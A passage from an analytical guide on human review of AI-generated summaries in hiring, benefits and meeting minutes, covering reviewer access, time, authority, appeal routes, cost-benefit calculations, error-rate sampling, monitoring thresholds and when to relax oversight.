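None of these rules gives a complete standard for review, but we can derive most of the standard from the purpose of independent review. Grace can base her conclusion on Nadia's application and interview only if she can open them, has time to go through them, understands them and is free to disagree with the tool. Others can tell she did this only if she records her reasons. Grace will still make mistakes, so Nadia needs a way to object.

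**Access to the source.** Kupor expects the output to identify the documents behind each determination, and those documents to stay accessible to the official. For an interview, the official needs the recording, since an error in the summary may come from the transcript. The organisation should keep the recording at least until the period for objections ends. A month is enough for a planning meeting, but not for a decision that a candidate can challenge three months later. If the source is no longer available, as was the case by the time of Owen's appraisal, the official should leave the summary out of the decision.

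An organisation should calculate how many hours review requires before it promises anyone a saving. Suppose 200 people apply and Grace needs 12 minutes to review each file, or 40 hours altogether. If her department gives her one four-hour afternoon, she has 72 seconds per candidate, which is too little time to review a file. None of the five tests includes a minimum time, and a target such as OPM's 80 days adds to the pressure to hurry.

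**Competence.** Grace has to know the job well enough to judge whether four months in charge of a budget is enough, and know the tool well enough to expect it to omit such details. Canada, the United States and the EU require some training for higher-risk systems. But according to The Legal 500, the EU has relaxed its general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must still support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

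A reviewer must have the authority to depart from the tool's output in practice, not only on paper. The European Commission gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that has formal human oversight, but where an algorithm determines drivers' pay and appeals rarely change anything. An office can undermine a reviewer's authority by accident. If Grace can accept "partial match" with a click but must justify any other rating to a committee, she will disagree less often than she should.

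The number of times officials depart from the tool's output can help show whether they are checking it, but only when compared with the tool's error rate, because even careful reviewers would rarely depart from an accurate tool. If sampling finds a material error in one summary in twenty, and officials have followed the tool in all of the last 200 cases, they have probably relied on about ten faulty summaries.

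**Reasons must come from the record.** "Lacks budget experience, see summary" shows a later reader only that Grace read the summary. A proper reason might be, "Ran a £200,000 events budget for four months (interview, minute 14), but has never prepared an annual budget." To write this, Grace would have had to find the passage, where she would have seen the tool's mistake. She might still reject Nadia, but for a true reason that Nadia can answer.

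People can reach a conclusion first and look for reasons afterwards, and a language model can draft reasons complete with page references. Grace should therefore record the strongest evidence against her decision as well, which forces her to look for what the summary may have left out. She should also note her own view of the candidate before opening the summary, since people catch more errors that way.

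Review must give Nadia a way to object, because she is the person most likely to notice the missing budget and could correct the mistake in one sentence. She has to know that the department used an AI summary, see what it contained, and be able to reach someone who can change the outcome. Ideally the department would show her the summary before deciding, when a correction is easy to make. If she can object only afterwards, whoever hears her objection should start from the recording, not the summary.

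The existing rules protect this route unevenly. Vought requires agencies to offer human review and appeals, where appropriate, for high-impact uses. For other uses, Kupor requires only that applicants found ineligible can still use existing ways of seeking reconsideration, and he states that this creates no new right. Nadia could therefore have less protection because her agency claims to have reviewed her file well, even if that claim is wrong in her case. An organisation should offer the same route to everyone, including people whose files it believes it reviewed properly.

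### Whether such review cancels the time saved

An obvious objection to these requirements is that they leave little reason to produce the summary. Grace would still have to read the application, listen to the interview and write her own reasons, as she would without the tool, and she would have to read the summary as well.

For some uses the objection is correct, and the organisation should accept it. If the saving depends on officials not reading the record, it comes from skipping the review that was supposed to make the tool safe, so the organisation can't count both the saving and the review as benefits.

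In other uses the saving can survive, because not every case needs the same depth. Suppose an officer takes 12 minutes to decide a benefit claim from the file alone. With a summary whose statements link to the file, she can check a claim that she intends to approve in 4 minutes. For any claim that she might refuse, she reads the whole file as well as the summary, which takes 13. If a is the share of claims that get the full reading, the average time in minutes is:

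4 × (1 − a) + 13 × a = 4 + 9a

The average review time stays below 12 minutes per claim as long as fewer than 8/9 of claims, or about 89%, need the full reading. If a fifth need it, the average is 5.8 minutes, and 200 claims take about 19 hours instead of 40. However, the officer will probably approve some ineligible claims after the shorter check. A programme may be able to accept those errors if the amounts are small, but not where a mistaken approval puts someone in danger.

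Hiring is different, because most applicants fail. If Grace has 200 candidates for ten places in the final round, 95% of them need the full reading, and the average time per candidate rises to 12.55 minutes. The department would spend almost two hours more than without the tool. It also can't treat the ten successful candidates as low-risk, because a mistake in one candidate's favour takes a place from another.

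A summary might still be worth having if it improved Grace's decisions, for example by drawing her attention to evidence she had missed. The department would have to show this by comparing decisions made with and without the summary. Otherwise, the department should change the tool's task. The tool could mark where each application and interview deals with each criterion, and leave the assessment blank. If this cut the reading from 12 minutes to 8, Grace would save about 13 hours over the 200 candidates. She would still have to look through the unmarked parts, because the tool failed to mention Nadia's budget and could also fail to mark it.

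## Deciding whether to deploy: tests, thresholds and monitoring

Before an organisation adopts the meeting tool, somebody has to estimate how much time it will save, what its errors will cost, and how anyone would notice if either figure changed. A sensible order of work is:

1. Write down what the tool is for and which uses to exclude.
2. Test it on the organisation's own meetings.
3. Set limits, such as the highest acceptable rate of material errors.
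4. Launch it to a small group.
5. Check a sample of the summaries for as long as people use the tool.
6. Restrict or withdraw the tool if it crosses a limit.

A team should set its limits before launch because people find it hard to be strict about a tool they already depend on. If it sets them after three months of use, it will probably choose limits that the tool meets.

### The purpose and the first test

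The stated purpose should be specific enough that a team can tell whether the tool has failed. For example, a team can check whether the tool saves the minute-taker 15 minutes a week without leaving attendees less sure of what they agreed, whereas almost any result would fit "improve productivity". The same page should list excluded uses, such as appraisals and disciplinary meetings, and name someone who can switch the tool off without asking permission.

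One weekly meeting produces too few summaries for a quick test, but five teams with similar meetings would produce 30 in six weeks. The test should include difficult meetings, such as those in a noisy room or with a lot of disagreement. After each meeting, somebody who attended writes down the decisions, promises and conditions before opening the summary, then compares both with the recording. The teams should agree beforehand what counts as a material error, and have two people judge the doubtful cases.

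This gives a rough value for p, and planting a few errors gives a rough value for d. The teams should time the work with the tool, including checking, and without it. A colleague should also take notes by hand at some meetings for comparison.

The other inputs are harder to measure because errors may surface only months later. The teams can ask how much it cost to correct past mistakes in handwritten minutes, but they should treat the answers as guesses.

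### Whether the tool is worth using

The formula for the expected loss per summary is L = p × (1 − d) × [r × c_fix + (1 − r) × c_perm]. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of summaries contain a material error and review catches half of these errors. People later correct 90% of the errors that review misses, at £10 each, and each error that nobody corrects costs £200. Then:

L = 0.10 × 0.5 × (0.9 × £10 + 0.1 × £200) = 0.05 × £29 = £1.45

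If the tool saves £5 of staff time per summary, review costs £2 and the expected loss with review is £1.45, the net gain is £5 − £2 − £1.45 = £1.55. Without review, the expected loss doubles to £2.90, but the net gain rises to £5 − £2.90 = £2.10. Checking every summary is not worthwhile here, because it costs £2 and prevents only £1.45 of loss.

Now suppose people start using the summaries for decisions in which an uncorrected error costs £20,000. If nothing else changes, the expected loss is about £100 per summary with review and £201 without. Review is well worth doing, since it prevents about £100 of loss for £2. But the team still shouldn't use the tool, because even with review they would lose about £97 on every summary. The tool would break even only if review caught about 98.5% of material errors at the same cost, and the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught about a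 third.

An organisation can therefore be right to insist on review and wrong to use the tool at all. With the other numbers unchanged, the best choice depends on the cost of an uncorrected error:

| Cost of an uncorrected error | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below £310 | Use the tool without checking every summary |
| £310 to £510 | Use the tool and check every summary |
| Above £510 | Don't use the tool |

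Human review is the best option here only in the narrow middle band, though people often propose it for any doubt about a tool. Better review would widen that band. If reviewers caught 90% of errors for the same £2, it would run from about £130 to £2,900.

Nobody will know the inputs this precisely, so a team should check how changing them affects the result. Each row below changes one number from the original example.

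| Change | Net gain with review | Net gain without review |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1.55 | £2.10 |
| 30% of summaries contain a material error, not 10% | −£1.35 | −£3.70 |
| Review catches a third of errors, not half | £1.07 | £2.10 |
| People correct half of the missed errors, not 90% | −£2.25 | −£5.50 |
| An uncorrected error costs £400, not £200 | £0.55 | £0.10 |
| The tool saves £3 of time, not £5 | −£0.45 | £0.10 |

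Two of these changes make the tool not worth using, with or without review, and one makes review worthwhile. The largest drop comes from changing r, the share of missed errors that somebody later corrects, which is also one of the hardest inputs to measure. If a tool is worth using only under optimistic assumptions, the team should either reject it or run a short trial to test those assumptions.

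Some forms of review are cheaper than checking everything. If each attendee confirms the action items under their own name, and this takes 90 seconds of staff time in total, the review costs 50p at £20 an hour. It pays for itself if it catches more than about 17% of material errors.

### Rare errors that an average hides

The £200 in the example may be an average of very different costs. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 uncorrected errors cost £100 each and the other one costs about £100,000. The average is still £200, so the formula gives the same result.

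Without review, one summary in 100 contains an error that nobody corrects, so the £100,000 error occurs once in 100,000 summaries. A team that meets 45 times a year should expect one less than once in 2,000 years, but an organisation with 2,000 such teams should expect about one a year. A trial of a few dozen meetings would not reveal this risk.

If the organisation bears the loss itself, the average is still a fair guide. With 90,000 summaries a year, it gains about £189,000 after allowing for the rare severe error, but this figure depends on a guess about an event nobody has seen. If that error costs £1 million, the expected loss without review rises to £11.90 per summary, more than twice what the tool saves.

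The average is no guide if the loss falls on someone else, as it did when Owen lost his pay rise. The organisation should therefore first list the worst realistic errors and exclude any use that isn't low-stakes, however rare those errors are. It should apply the formula only to the remaining uses.

### How much time such tools save

The £5 in the example is 15 minutes of somebody's time at £20 an hour. The British government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, give some idea of whether that figure is realistic.

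The largest trial gave 20,000 government employees a Copilot licence for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day. This figure comes from a survey in which 7,115 users chose a range of minutes saved, and the researchers took the middle of each range. The trial had no comparison group, so the result depends on how well people could judge how long their work would have taken without the tool.

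*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the figures are self-reported. The department estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, but the estimate was 10 to 12 minutes before it adjusted for users' interest in AI.

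The department describes the 19 minutes as a saving across eight routine tasks, but it seems to be the average saving per task, because the department's estimates for the eight tasks average about 19 minutes. Those estimates add up to more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe. Transcribing or summarising meetings had the smallest saving, at 9 minutes a day. Some users said that checking the output took as much time as the tool saved.

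The Department for Business and Trade measured savings on individual tasks in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave out 1,000 licences, and 300 users completed a diary of what they had done with Copilot in a week. They used it most often to transcribe or summarise meetings, and reported saving an average of 1.2 hours each time. The saving fell to 0.7 hours when the department counted the time as lost if nobody used the output or if the person had done the task only because they had Copilot. This adjustment makes sense because someone who would never have written minutes doesn't save an hour when a tool writes them.

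The department also watched 11 people do four kinds of task with or without Copilot. Those with Copilot summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for those without. But they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, a task on which people had recorded a saving of 0.6 hours in their diaries. These groups had only two or three people each, so the result is little more than a reason to be cautious about self-reports. The method didn't suit meeting summaries, so the department never observed the time saved on them, which is the saving that matters most for the team's tool.

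At £20 an hour, 0.7 hours is worth £14 and 9 minutes is worth £3. Without review, the tool in the example would gain £11.10 per summary at the higher figure and 10p at the lower. The two time savings aren't strictly comparable, since one is per task and the other per day, but the gap shows why a team should time its own work.

Activity logs give better evidence than surveys. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports on a six-month experiment at 66 large firms, in which Microsoft gave randomly chosen workers access to Copilot. Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than workers without it, and the difference was 3.6 hours for workers who used Copilot in more than half the weeks. Workers with access also finished documents moderately faster, but the time they spent in meetings did not change significantly. The researchers explain that people can change their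 email habits on their own, while changing meetings requires coordinating with others.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which seems to come from the same research programme, covers over 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Microsoft sells Copilot, but random allocation and activity logs make this much stronger evidence than the British surveys. Workers were most likely to use Copilot to summarise meetings, but the researchers saw no reduction in meeting time comparable to the reduction in email time. Summaries apparently didn't lead people to attend fewer meetings, though they may have saved time on writing minutes, which meeting hours don't include.

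Saving time doesn't necessarily mean that people get more done. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), researchers asked workers how AI had changed their working time and output on particular tasks. The two changes were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.008), and 36.1% of users reported lower output. The researchers expect output to rise as people gain experience. The study isn't conclusive because workers estimated their own output. The Department for Business and Trade also found no robust evidence of higher productivity, but it collected little data on the question.

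Counting output can miss useful work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers, found that much of their work with AI led to understanding before it led to any code, and some never led to code at all. A meeting summary doesn't produce anything countable either. The most useful measure may be the share of promised tasks that people finish on time. The team can compare this share over a few months before and after it adopts the tool. Other changes in the team's work could also explain a difference, but this would at least measure what the summaries are for.

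### Time that colleagues lose

When AI takes the minutes, the person who used to take them may save time but leave more work for readers. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI moving work to the recipient. When senders didn't review AI output, recipients had to verify claims, cut through padding or redo the work. One respondent particularly disliked AI-written emails with a request to verify their accuracy, because the sender should have done that.

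The team's tool does much the same if it emails eight people an unchecked summary with a warning to check it. Readers need the label to know what they are reading, but someone should still take responsibility for the text.

In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 55% of 299 respondents said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. Their suspicions may sometimes have been wrong. But the survey's question about time saved covered only the respondent's own tool, and surveys of this kind leave out the time colleagues spend handling the output. The British trials mostly relied on users' reports of their own savings, so they could have missed that time too.

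Another widely quoted figure, that "workslop" (low-quality AI-generated work) costs $186 a month per employee, probably overstates the problem. It comes from a September 2025 survey of 1,150 US desk workers by BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab. According to Fortune (2025), 40% had encountered workslop in the past month, and they spent just under two hours dealing with each piece. But AB magazine reports that this was only about 20 minutes more than they would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, the extra cost is closer to $31 a month.

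Small delays add up when a summary has many readers. If each of the eight attendees spends one extra minute on a long-winded summary, the cost is £2.67 at £20 an hour, more than the £2.10 the team was gaining. The team should therefore time the readers as well as the note-taker.

### How many summaries to check

If the organisation checks 150 summaries and finds no material errors, the tool's true error rate could still be about 2%. At an error rate of u, the chance that all 150 summaries are free of material errors is (1 − u)^150, which is 5% when u is about 2% and smaller at any higher rate. Statisticians call this 2% a 95% upper bound. When a check finds no material errors, dividing 3 by the number of summaries checked gives a good approximation of the bound.

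If the checkers find one error in the 150, the upper bound rises to about 3%, and if they find five, it rises to about 7%. A stricter limit needs a much larger sample:

| Limit on the error rate | Summaries to check, if none has a material error | Time for one team with 45 meetings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 8 months |
| 5% | 59 | 1.3 years |
| 2% | 149 | 3.3 years |
| 1% | 299 | 6.6 years |
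| 0.1% | 2,995 | 67 years |

A single team can't show in a reasonable time that its tool meets a 1% limit. It could pool its results with other teams if their meetings are similar, but checking is still expensive. At 45 minutes for each hour-long transcript, checking 150 summaries would take over 110 hours and cost about £2,250. At a gain of £2.10 per summary, the organisation would need more than 1,000 summaries to recover this cost, which is reasonable for a large organisation but not for one team.

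The team doesn't need such a strict limit if errors do little harm. In the original example, the unreviewed tool breaks even when 17% of summaries contain a material error. If the team checks 30 summaries and finds at most one error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 15%, which is below the break-even rate. A tool with a true error rate of 10% is worth using but would usually fail this test, so the team may need a larger sample before rejecting it.

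These calculations assume that the sample is random and that the checkers find every error. If they find only a third of them, the true error rate could be about 6% even with a clean sample of 150. The organiser should therefore test the checkers with planted errors too.

Rare types of meeting need their own sample. Suppose the 150 summaries cover 145 planning meetings and five calls with suppliers. The overall upper bound is 2%, but five clean summaries alone give an upper bound of 45%, and the result for planning meetings is a poor guide to supplier calls. A random sample would need about 1,770 summaries to include 59 supplier calls. Picking supplier calls deliberately is much quicker, and leaving the tool off for them is quicker still. Speakers need the same attention, since a sample in which one colleague hardly talks cannot show whether the tool gets her words right.

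### Launching, monitoring and stopping

The first group should be small enough for the organiser to know everyone who reads the summaries, and should include people willing to complain. During the launch, it makes sense to check every summary, even if the calculation shows that checking isn't worthwhile. The checks catch errors and provide better estimates of p and d for deciding whether to expand.

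After that, somebody other than the tool's main supporter should choose summaries at random and compare them with the recordings. The team also needs to decide in advance how many errors are too many. Suppose it acts when five or more summaries in a batch of 20 contain a material error. If the true rate is still 10%, about 4% of batches will reach that threshold by chance. If the rate has risen to 30%, about 76% of batches will reach it. A threshold of four would detect more deterioration but also interrupt a sound tool more often.

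A weekly team needs over five months to produce 20 summaries, which is too slow for serious errors. It should therefore also act on certain single events:

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| A material error reaches a client, or somebody uses a summary for an excluded purpose | Switches off automatic emails that day and traces everyone who relied on the summary |
| Five or more summaries in a batch of 20 contain a material error | Checks every summary again, and limits the tool to meetings it handles well |
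| The next batch is no better | Withdraws the tool |
| Fresh timings show no saving | Withdraws the tool, even if the summaries are accurate |

The last row is easy to forget, because a tool that causes no trouble can stay in use, and keep recording everyone, for years after it has stopped being useful.

Withdrawing a tool requires steps beyond cancelling its subscription. The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing the risks of AI agents leaves the retirement of agents to future work, but suggests that it should cover exporting or deleting data, revoking the agent's credentials and preserving the evidence needed for audits, among other steps. For the meeting tool, this includes removing its access to calendars and email.

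### Changes that require a new assessment

Test results apply to a particular tool in a particular use. Five kinds of change can make them out of date:

| Change | Example | What may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the language model | The error rate, and the kinds of mistake readers have learned to expect |
| New type of data | The team starts discussing clients' health | The estimate of the worst realistic error |
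| New audience | Managers who missed the meeting get the summary | The detection rate, and how easily a correction reaches everyone |
| New permission | The tool can create tasks that the client sees | The time available to catch an error, and the cost of correcting it |
| New downstream use | A manager consults old summaries for appraisals | The claim that the use is low-stakes |

The amount of testing should depend on the change. After a change of model, the team can run the new version on the old test recordings and compare the errors. A team that deletes recordings after a month may no longer have them, but it could record a few scripted meetings that include hedged suggestions, unclear promises and easily confused numbers. Nobody would mind the team keeping these, and the script would contain the right answers.

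If people want to use the tool's output for a new purpose, the team has to start again from the first step. A test may show that 98% of the summaries are free of material errors, but not whether it is acceptable for an employee to lose a pay rise because of an error in the other 2%.

Suppliers may change a model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice. If the length or style of the summaries changes suddenly, the person who checks the samples should ask the supplier whether the model has changed. Small changes, such as a new font in the email, don't need notice or follow-up.

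### When to relax review

The Singapore companion report recommends relaxing approval requirements for AI agents only after they have demonstrated their reliability. It also recommends basing the level of oversight on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action.

Applied to the meeting tool, this would allow Ruth to stop approving every planning summary once enough of them have been accurate. It would not allow the tool to start sending tasks to a client, because even 150 good summaries are evidence only of how well it drafts summaries of planning meetings, not of how well it would act on them.

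The evidence of reliability comes from reviewers, who may pay less attention as they grow more confident in the tool. Suppose that all year, 10% of summaries contain a material error. In January, reviewers catch half of these errors, so they report problems in 5% of summaries. By June they catch only a tenth and report problems in 1%. The tool appears to have become five times as reliable, although its error rate hasn't changed, and the team might relax its review when reviewers are already missing 90% of errors.

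The companion report describes warnings from the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity about approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation prompts and approve them without looking.

The British trials also show why a lack of reported errors is weak evidence. At the Department for Business and Trade, 43% of respondents said they had never encountered false or misleading information from Copilot, and 22% said they had. But some users admitted they didn't check every output. In 48% of cases where people used Copilot for a meeting, they spent less time on quality assurance than they would have without it. The summaries may have needed less checking, but people may also have missed more errors.

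Before it relaxes review, the team should therefore use planted errors to measure the detection rate again, then divide the reported error rate by the detection rate. In June, a reported rate of 1% divided by a detection rate of 0.1 gives a true error rate of 10%, which is no improvement. If reviewers had still been catching half of the errors, the true rate would have been 2%, and the team would have had good reason to check less.

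The team could reduce routine approval without reducing oversight. The companion report cites Anthropic figures suggesting that experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. Similarly, Ruth could stop approving each summary, while attendees still confirmed the tasks under their own names and somebody compared one summary in five with its recording. If the supplier then changed the model, Ruth would go back to approving every summary until the new version had passed its own test.
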